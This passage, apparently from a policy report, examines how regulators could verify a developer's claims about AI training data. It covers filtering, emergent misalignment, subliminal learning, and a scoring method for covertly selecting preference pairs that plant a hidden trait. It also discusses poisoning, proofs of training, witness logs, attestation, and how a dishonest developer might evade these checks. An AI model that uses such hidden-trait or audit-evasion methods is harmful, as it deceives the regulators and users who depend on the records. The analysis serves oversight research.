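A later experiment makes filtering look far less durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The two results are hard to compare because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve partly because the model picks up the style, whereas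 O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. A rule that required "resistance to fine-tuning" would mean little unless it specified how to measure that resistance.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make the model's ignorance last about 20 times longer. Every 50 training steps, they took some of the removed documents and adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. Larkfield could do the same with pathogen protocols, which would probably make its model safer. But it could then no longer claim to have trained the model without using pathogen protocols. A law that prohibited any use of such documents would rule out this method.

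A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented the models from using the abstracts in this way, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

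This limits the guarantee considerably, since many AI products can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the document directly, so the model may add little. Their reply is fair for a clear set of instructions, but less so for a scattered technical literature that a novice could not follow without help. Larkfield's exclusion claim therefore supports a conclusion about the information the model can provide without search, and the government would need separate evidence about the model's capabilities when it has access to outside documents.

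### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering works less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that developers can filter out precise scientific facts because these come from a small number of documents. They suggest that a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal, requires no precise knowledge, and that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

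A model can also pick up tendencies from data that appears to concern something else. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The model began to give malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on a second dataset, in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, did not have the same effect.

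That comparison poses a problem for anyone who wants to certify data by its content. A scanner for insecure code would flag both datasets, although only one harmed the model's character. The model seems to have learned from the deception, which lies in the relation between the request and the answer.

The effect of training data also depends on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment that follows narrow training as broad but uneven, with some test questions affected much more than others. A model's internal activity on those questions before the training helped them predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The same examples may therefore affect two models differently, in which case an auditor cannot predict the effect from the dataset alone.

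### Traits in strings of numbers

An expert can at least recognise insecure code, but in another 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune a "student", which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's much more often than before. They found similar effects when the data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

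Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered outputs, and a control student trained on outputs from a teacher with no special instruction. In one case, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers. It also varied greatly between models. Google's Gemma showed less of it than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. A few animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured them.

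An auditor could not have found the trait by examining the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists produced by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The original effect depends mainly on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. An instruction to love owls shifts this list in a particular direction, which slightly changes every output, including the model's choice of random numbers. A student that learns to imitate those choices acquires nearly the same shift. That direction also represents owls in a copy of the same model, but other models represent owls differently, so training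 on the random numbers does not shift them towards owls. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in the teacher but left the instruction in place, students trained on its random numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text around the question. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original 9%. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style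 training. A post on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right...*, replies that larger add-ons can also transmit traits but need more varied data.

If Nief and colleagues are right, random numbers are an unreliable way to pass on a trait, and frontier developers who train all the weights may be largely safe from it. But there is another route, which does not require a shared base model. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Aden-Ali and colleagues, describes how to hide a trait by selecting from existing data. The data consists of pairs of answers to the same question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Someone picks a secret instruction s and uses a model to give each pair a score:

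w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)].

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, with or without the instruction. The score is high when the instruction makes the model favour the preferred answer more strongly. Training another model on only the high-scoring pairs pushes it to behave as if it had received the instruction, even though nobody has written or altered any of the answers.

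*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested this by using a small OLMo model to select pairs, then training that model and four unrelated ones on them. The selected pairs strengthened the intended trait more than randomly selected pairs did. One of the secret instructions gave the model the sole purpose of causing others maximum suffering. An auditor who sampled such pairs would find ordinary answers to ordinary questions, because the signal comes from which pairs were left out.

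These results cast less doubt on claims about dangerous knowledge. Lecture notes from MIT interpret subliminal effects as strengthening tendencies a model already has, rather than giving it entirely new information. A list of random numbers might make Larkfield's model more willing to help a terrorist, but is unlikely to teach it a laboratory procedure it has never encountered.

### What to record about synthetic data

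Inspecting synthetic data does not reveal every effect it will have on a model trained on it, so a guarantee about the data has to include its origin. At a minimum, the manifest should identify the exact version of the model that produced each dataset, preferably with a hash of its weights, and the base model that version came from. A regulator could then see whether the teacher and student are related. If somebody later discovered a backdoor in the teacher, which a few hundred planted documents might have caused, Larkfield could find every model trained on the teacher's output.

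The record should also include the instructions the teacher received, because in the owl experiment the same model produced harmless or biased numbers depending on its instructions. In experiments on models that act as agents, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generating model and its prompts affected the traits students acquired.

The record should also include models that judge or select data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a model with a hidden favourite animal only chose between answers, but training another model on those choices could still shift it towards that animal. The effect was inconsistent, but a second round of training sometimes strengthened it. The EU template's question about synthetic data might not cover a model that only graded or filtered other people's text.

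Such a record would not show that the teacher was free of bad traits, which its developer may not know about. Better tests may help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tried. It also presents a method that detected and prevented the transfer of hidden traits in its experiments without harming the student's performance. But those experiments used one seven-billion-parameter model and a preference for animals, so a regulator could not yet rely on the method to certify a frontier developer's data.

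### Which exclusion claims predict behaviour

An exclusion claim predicts a model's abilities fairly well when it covers specialised knowledge that appears in few documents and that a model cannot easily infer. Even then, a regulator should test the finished model, since a test measures the ability directly. The claim is still useful because a test cannot easily show why a model failed. A model may fail because its developer trained it to refuse, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can bring the answers back. If the developer also filtered the data, it is more likely that the model lacks the knowledge. This matters most for models with public weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

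Excluding bad examples from the training data predicts very little about a model's character, such as whether it is honest, is fair or refuses to help criminals. Larkfield could produce an abusive model after removing every insulting sentence from its data, or a polite one without removing any. A regulator concerned with a model's conduct would do better to test it directly, and to use the training records to look for causes when something goes wrong.

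Other exclusion claims matter even if they do not predict how the model will behave. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details from pretraining data. A person may object to a company's use of her medical records even if the model never repeats them. Developers should keep images of child abuse out of their data regardless of what a model would learn from them. In a copyright dispute, the author may object to the use of her book itself, and showing that the model cannot recite a line of it would not resolve her complaint.

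The purpose of a claim also determines which errors matter. A biology filter can miss some documents and still keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary because losing harmless papers mattered little for their purpose. For copyright, a single copy of a novel left in the training data makes the claim "we did not use this book" false, even if it has no measurable effect on the model. Larkfield could reasonably support a claim about dangerous knowledge with a classifier and tests of the model. To support a claim about a novel, it would need an accurate list of works and evidence that it had trained on nothing else.

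## Proofs that a model was trained on the declared data

To show that it trained only on the data in its manifest, Larkfield would have to connect the manifest to the finished weights. A proof of training data, as Choi and colleagues defined it, has to convince a verifier that the declared data alone produced those weights.

In theory, a regulator could train the model again on the declared data and compare the weights. But each audit would take as much computation as the original run, so a government that audited every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. The comparison would also fail because hardware carries out the calculations slightly differently each time, so no two runs end with exactly the same weights. Practical methods therefore split the run into pieces and check those.

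### Replaying a run from its checkpoints

Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a long training run. In the protocol that Choi and colleagues propose, the developer gives the verifier these checkpoints along with the data, the code and the settings. For each segment of training between two consecutive checkpoints, the verifier must decide whether the declared data would have turned the first checkpoint into the second.

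A verifier first has to stop the developer from working backwards from the finished weights. A dishonest developer could declare a harmless dataset, present the finished weights as its "random" starting point, and report that training took no steps. It could also write or reorder examples so that honest training on them would produce the weights it wanted.

The protocol prevents this by not letting the developer choose the initial weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. Public formulas turn the seed into the initial weights and the data order, so changing any example changes both. The developer also cannot tailor an example to a particular point in training, because it does not know where the example will fall in the order until the dataset is final.

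The verifier can then replay a segment. She loads a checkpoint, trains on the data declared for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. She has to accept a small difference because of the hardware variations. Replay is the most reliable test, but it takes as much compute as the original training of that segment, so she can replay only a few segments.

A cheaper test makes use of brief overfitting. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

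M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where the loss is higher the worse the model predicts. If Larkfield used d in the seventh segment, M should usually peak at the checkpoint that ends that segment. The verifier doesn't need to calculate this for every document, since a random 1% of each segment is enough to show the pattern. At that rate, the new tests cost about 1.3% of the original training run, not counting any replays.

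The team tried the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They simulated several kinds of cheating:

- **Joining two runs.** They attached the end of one training run to the beginning of another, which would let a developer hide the data behind the second run's early stages. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data declared before it. When the team smoothed over a jump with invented checkpoints, those showed no peaks.
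- **Leaving data out.** They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in a segment. The overfitting test gave an upper limit on the missing share, and it distinguished even small omissions from honest training.
- **Adding data.** They trained on undeclared text in one segment. The overfitting test missed this even when the extra text was half as large as the segment. However, the weights moved unusually far during the segment, which would lead a verifier to replay it. This worked for 50% more text of the same kind and for 5% more data of a different kind, computer code.

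The verifier misses small additions of undeclared data because she can test only the documents she has been given. Her only other evidence is how far the weights moved, which a few extra documents barely affect. The smallest addition in the experiment, 5% of a segment, was about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained came to roughly a sixtieth of that. Even if the verifier replayed the right segment, the effect of so few documents might be within the variation she has to allow for between hardware. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, two of the main problems a regulator would want it to detect.

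The protocol also requires a fixed dataset. A developer can add data in large instalments, each with its own seed, but the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training. The verifier sees the developer's data, weights and code, though Choi's team suggests that the developer might hand over only hashes and supply the real files on a secure computer during the check.

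### Proving every step in zero knowledge

Cryptographers have tried to remove both weaknesses, the missed additions and the loss of secrecy. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel et al., 2023) defines a proof in which the developer publishes one commitment to its dataset and another to its model, then proves that running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model. The verifier sees neither the data nor the weights. The proof covers every calculation in the training, so a dishonest developer has a negligible chance of passing, whether it used one undeclared example or a million.

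To build such a proof, the developer has to express training as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Most of the work in training a language model is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm a sum without adding it up. In each round, she sends the developer a random number, and the developer's reply halves the remaining problem. Thirty rounds reduce a sum of a billion terms to a single value, which she checks against the commitments. A false total would pass only if one of her random numbers were among a few unlucky values in an enormous range. For operations that are not sums, such as the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table.

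Checking a proof takes the verifier little computation, but producing one takes the developer an enormous amount. Garg's team proved the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 262,144 records. Training took about one second and the proof took more than an hour. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of training for deep learning, and Liu and Sharma cite its speed as under a second per update for 10 million parameters. Proving time depends heavily on the kind of network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes for each training iteration of an image classifier.

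The largest models in this line of work have 13 billion parameters, but the proofs cover only fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, a typical add-on has about 82,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 26 million in the matrix. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one such step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

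The gap exists partly because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The proof fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

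At 249 seconds a step, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take one processor about 29 days to prove. A company could shorten this by proving different steps on different processors, so the cost is bearable for a valuable product. If proving pretraining also took a thousand times as long as the training itself, a three-month run would take about 250 years to prove on the same machines. The ratio could well be higher, because pretraining changes all the weights at every step. In LoRA fine-tuning the original weights never change, so the developer commits to them only once, which takes between about three and nine minutes for these models.

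These proofs also have a confidentiality problem. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which the verifier needs to check the proof. Developers often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

### Tying the proof to a data policy

A regulator may care less about the exact files than about whether the developer followed a rule. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* builds the rule into the proof. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a hash tree that covers each example along with its source and licence, and a hash of the policy, which can set quotas for different kinds of data. The proof for each training step then has to show that:

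- every example in the batch belongs to the tree;
- the update followed the declared training method, within a small tolerance for rounding;
- no category of data has exceeded its quota for that pass through the dataset.

The developer can choose batches from a public seed, so that anyone can work out which entries it used, or keep the choice secret and prove only that the entries were eligible. Software combines the step proofs into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in less than a fifth of a second. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, which looks much faster than Liao's system, but the two are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported. The simplified arithmetic makes the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

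The certificate is excellent evidence that a developer kept to its quotas, but only if the developer labelled the data correctly, and outsiders cannot check the labels because the data is hidden. The certificate also covers only training that starts from an existing model, so it excludes that model's pretraining data, which is usually nearly all the data.

### Training Witnesses

A developer could avoid most of this expense by recording every step but checking only some of them. Liu and Sharma published such a system, Training Witnesses, in September 2026. A program runs alongside the training software and does the following at each step:

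1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data, and the optimiser's state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps from step to step).
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It draws a random number that depends on the records so far. In the experiments, this selects about 1% of steps for checking.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the old weights, repeats the declared update on the recorded batch and compares the results.
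5. It adds the hash of the previous record, signs the new one and moves on to a fresh signing key.

The trainer has to commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will check it. The trainer cannot insert an extra update between two recorded steps, because the weights at the end of one must match the weights at the start of the next. It also cannot repeat the run until the random draws miss its false steps, because each attempt has its own number and an abandoned attempt counts as a failure.

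Storing and comparing billions of weights at every step would be far too slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which shrinks it, and hashes the result to get a fingerprint. If the multiplication shrinks a row of 2,000 weights to 20 numbers, any change to 20 or fewer weights in that row is certain to alter the fingerprint. A trainer who knows the random matrix can find changes that leave the fingerprint intact, but they must affect at least 21 weights in the row, so a spot check is more likely to find a changed weight.

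The data fingerprints work on short runs of tokens, so a verifier can look up a single passage without having the whole document, but they match only exact wording. The system also measures the size of the compiled training program, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside the code.

Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters, using at most two GPUs. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In separate tests, the system almost always detected when training sequences had been substituted, added or removed, once the changes were large enough to matter for poisoning. The method of Choi and colleagues was poor at detecting additions.

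The checks a verifier can run depend on what the trainer gives her. With the final weights and the signed record, she can take a text she already has, such as the questions in a benchmark test, and find out whether the trainer secretly used it. To check the declared training data, she needs that data too. Liu and Sharma promise protection against what they call exclusion attacks, in which a trainer falsely claims to have withheld a sample, only if she has it. If a company offers only online access to its model, as many frontier developers do, an outsider can run neither kind of check. Larkfield would have to give a regulator the weights in confidence, and also the data if the regulator is to run every check.

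The verifier must trust the checking program as well as the mathematics, because the replays take place on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make it hard to copy or alter, and add what they call "best-effort" measures to stop the trainer's software from interfering with it. They also assume that inspecting the starting weights would reveal anything the trainer had hidden in them.

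### What a 1% check catches

If the program checks each step with probability 1%, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time. If the trainer makes f false steps, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.99ᶠ.

| False steps | Chance that all escape, checking 1% of steps | Chance that all escape, checking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
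| 250 | 8% | Practically zero |
| 459 | 1% | Practically zero |

Random checks are therefore good at catching a trainer who cheats throughout the run, such as by mixing a pirate library into the data, but poor at catching one who cheats only once. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false step, the program would have to check 95% of the run, which is nearly the same as training the model again.

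The trainer partly controls the number of false steps. If Larkfield scattered 250 undeclared documents across 250 steps, it would have a 92% chance of getting caught. But 250 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used would fit into a single batch of the GPT-2 run described above, which would reduce the chance to 1%. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run, so their high detection rates do not apply to this case. The concentrated version might not work as an attack. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through the data, and a backdoor from one early batch might fade during the rest of training, although a trainer could choose a late batch instead.

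The table also assumes that every check of a false step exposes it. That assumption is reasonable when the trainer uses undeclared data, because this changes the optimiser's state as well as the weights, and the program compares the state in full. The formal guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who edits the weights directly and leaves the optimiser's state unchanged. In the worst case that the proof by Liu and Sharma allows, the edit does not alter the fingerprint, so the check depends on comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the edit affected 21 weights out of 2 billion, a 1% check would catch it about once in 10 billion attempts.

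An edit this small may be useless to an attacker. With full knowledge of the fingerprint, Liu and Sharma tried to attack a 100-million-parameter model, but they could not change its answers much without altering the fingerprint or ruining the model's performance on ordinary text. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a small model and does not rule out a cleverer attack.

### True records of bad data

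Even a perfect proof of training data shows only which data the developer used, not whether the data was sound. A poisoned page that Larkfield listed in its manifest would pass all of these checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for computers that can prove where they got their information. Such a computer can prove that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

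The regulator therefore also has to examine the data or test the model, and a test can mislead her too. Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can pass many certification schemes with a model that behaves quite differently in use.

Their remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test examples, so that the developer cannot prepare for them. The auditor then draws new examples at random from the kind of cases the model will be used on, and the developer proves in zero knowledge how the committed model performs on them. The auditor should not reuse these examples in another audit, because the developer has now seen them.

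The sample size determines how precisely the auditor can estimate a model's error rate. Suppose she wants a model with an error rate of at most 5%, and she passes any model with a measured rate of up to 7%. With 10,000 fresh examples, she would fail a model that meets the 5% target less than once in a thousand audits. She would also pass a model whose true error rate is above 9% less than once in a thousand audits.

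Liang and colleagues use the same order for language models. In their tests, proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on a passage of 512 tokens took 131 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 passages would take one processor about 15 days. They call their system a proof of training, but it establishes only how well the resulting model does on the auditor's examples, not what data the developer used.

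Fresh examples measure accuracy or fairness well, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor, since the auditor does not know the trigger and is unlikely to draw it by chance. Luck and colleagues note that using fresh examples also does not work for proofs of training, because the developer necessarily chooses the training data. They suggest getting that data from trusted outsiders, for example by having each person sign their own record. Publishers could similarly sign licensed books, but nobody can sign for the open web.

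### From two billion parameters to a frontier run

The largest K2-Horizon model has more than 180 times as many parameters as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. Their main speed measurements also covered only 100 million training tokens, compared with 15.1 trillion for K2-Horizon's pretraining. The overhead in those tests was low partly because data was copied while the processors were waiting for each other. Large clusters also spend time waiting, so the overhead might stay low, but somebody would have to measure it. On a run that cost $100 million, an extra 19% would add $19 million.

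Developers train frontier models in stages, so the record for each stage has to begin with the exact weights the previous stage produced. A full record of K2-Horizon would also need a chain of records for each of its five specialist copies and a record of the merger. If any stage has no record, a developer could train on undeclared data in that stage, then use the resulting weights to start a stage that trains only on declared data.

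Machines also fail during long training runs, and engineers commonly resume from an earlier checkpoint, abandoning the work done since. A rule that treated every abandoned attempt as cheating would fail many honest developers, but one that allowed unlimited restarts would let dishonest developers discard the attempts in which a check caught them cheating. A regulator would probably have to require developers to keep the records of abandoned attempts and explain why they were abandoned.

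Reinforcement learning is a partial exception to the need for fixed data, because a witness program can record each batch as the model learns from it. However, the record would not show how the batch was produced. If Larkfield's graders rewarded the model for reciting pirated novels, the chain would contain the model's attempts and their scores, but a verifier would need separate evidence about the graders.

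Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machines, but they are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues hope to reduce the overhead by using number formats that suit both training and proving, and by reusing commitments to weights that do not change. Reusing commitments helps much more with fine-tuning than with pretraining. Liu and Sharma describe *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

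For a frontier developer, the witness approach is closer to practical use. Its weakest point is the scrambled program, because the developer owns the machines and could study the program for months. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the scrambling with cryptographic proofs of the checking program, but they chose scrambling because it is faster. Secure chips could also protect the program from the machine's owner. Such protection matters more for regulation than for the system's original purpose of helping researchers trust each other's published results, since a company might spend a fortune on faking a training record to hide its use of pirated works, and few academics would spend that much.

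## Attestation by secure hardware

Scrambling a checking program makes it harder to tamper with, but the machine's owner can still read its memory. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer, sometimes a whole virtual machine, whose contents the computer's operator cannot normally read or change. The chip can also sign reports about what is running inside that environment. The technique is already in commercial use. Allen and colleagues note that nearly half the blocks on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, come from systems that use trusted computing.

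When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software to produce a "measurement". It encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the surrounding system never receives. On request, the chip produces a report containing the measurement, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A remote verifier can check the signature and compare the measurement with the hash of the program she expected.

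Training a language model on secure hardware takes two kinds of protected chip. An Intel or AMD processor runs the virtual machine, and one or more graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU's protections. Nvidia fuses an identity key into each GPU, and the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU also encrypts its traffic to and from the main processor and supplies its own signed attestation report.

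### From a signed report to a claim about data

An ordinary report identifies only the program. *Laminator* (2024) presented the first framework for using such reports to tie a model to its training dataset, and *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. Larkfield could use the *PAL\*M* method to attest a training run as follows.

1. The regulator reads the training program, notes its hash and sends Larkfield a fresh random number, so that Larkfield cannot answer with an old report.
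2. The chip measures the virtual machine that contains the program and starts it. The program obtains the GPU's signed report.
3. The program hashes the settings and the model's design. It also hashes each training record as it reads it.
4. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
5. It puts all these hashes and the random number into a report, which the chip signs.
6. The regulator checks the signatures, the random number and the program's hash. She then compares the data's fingerprint with Larkfield's manifest, and the weights' fingerprint with the model on sale.

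Attestation produces a signed statement that a particular program read the dataset with a given fingerprint and wrote a given set of weights. The regulator does not see the data or the weights.

The third step is harder than it looks. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where Larkfield could swap a file between the hashing and the training. The program therefore has to hash each record at the moment of use. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which turns each record dᵢ and its position i into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime q:

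F = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q.

Because the fingerprint is calculated by multiplication, it stays the same if the records are processed in a different order, but changes if a record is replaced, repeated or dropped. Including each record's position in the calculation exposes an owner who supplies record 7 when the program requested record 12. If the manifest uses an ordinary hash, a separate attested run can calculate both that hash and the multiplied fingerprint from the same files.

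This is unusually good evidence that the declared data for a single run is complete. If the regulator has read the program and found only one way for data to enter, Larkfield cannot add an undeclared book without changing the fingerprint. As with Training Witnesses, the regulator must also rule out data hidden in the program or the starting weights, and each stage of training needs its own report.

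### Speed and scale

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The run took 425 minutes with fingerprinting and 401 without, an increase of just under 6%. With fingerprinting, fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. The runs without fingerprinting also used a protected virtual machine, so these figures exclude the time added by the protection itself.

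That slowdown depends heavily on how much the GPUs have to communicate. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight newer B200 GPUs, with and without protection, on the same machine. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. The increase was 11% for a 43-billion-parameter model of another design and 24% when they used a more compact number format. Almost all of the added time came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but the comparison is well controlled. They measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

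Older measurements showed much larger slowdowns. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for the largest GPT-2 model. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 slowdown to about three times. The two studies divided the work among GPUs differently, so the gap between their results does not reflect hardware progress alone. Settings also affect performance when running finished models. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1% to 3% in a well-configured system, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5% to 20.2% under load.

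None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a frontier run. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one protected virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384, which would require at least 2,048 virtual machines, each with its own report. The fingerprints are easy to combine, because multiplying the products for the parts gives the product for the whole. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open what to do if some of the machines are corrupt. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network, but Nvidia's protected mode blocks this, so the data must take a slower encrypted route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects training speed. They expect a new connection standard to remove the detour once the hardware supports it.

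### What the verifier has to trust

A regulator who relies on attestation first has to trust the chip maker. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together Nvidia's design from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component of the system is open source. A government might extend this trust to a domestic supplier but not to a rival country's. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, whose audit system appears below, suggest running the same job on chips from several makers. A forger would then have to defeat every maker's chip, but a leak from any one of them would expose the secret data.

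Anyone who obtained a valid signing key could sign reports of training that never happened, so the verifier depends on the hardware makers to guard the keys and revoke compromised ones. She also depends on whoever checked that the measured program does what it should.

Finally, she has to trust whoever physically holds the machine. Researchers with physical access have broken attestation on current Intel and AMD processors and, through them, on Nvidia's GPUs, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD takes the same view. Nvidia aims to stop "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

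Those limits are reasonable for the customers the vendors had in mind. A hospital that rents computers wants to keep its records from the cloud company, so the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* adds a misbehaving host machine to the usual list of attackers. The cloud company could probably mount a physical attack, but it would risk its whole business to read one customer's files. According to Bertani's *Confidential Computing*, the industry consortium aims to make attacks by a platform's owner or operator not "economically or logically viable".

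Larkfield may own its machines and, as with the scrambled program, has far more to gain from defeating the protection. Attestation would still be useful against a rogue employee who has only remote access, but it is strong evidence about the company's own conduct only if somebody else guards the hardware. A regulator could, for example, accept reports only from listed chips at a site that a neutral party controls.

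### Watching the network

Some researchers would rather monitor the developer's computers from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers where to attach network taps, devices that copy passing traffic. Tapping a single chip's connections would be very difficult. Taps between servers, or further out, are more practical but reveal less about the calculations.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes that an auditor's device tap the traffic between machines during training. The machines exchange gradients, the changes to the weights that each computes from its share of the data. An undeclared document would alter these messages. The device hashes them, and the auditor later picks a training step. Larkfield repeats that step from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that the declared data produces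 the recorded messages.

This works only if the calculations are exactly repeatable, and in ordinary training they are not. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the changes would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, not counting the proofs. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten for special verification chips. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, a common frontier design that uses only part of the network for each token. It also cannot observe traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

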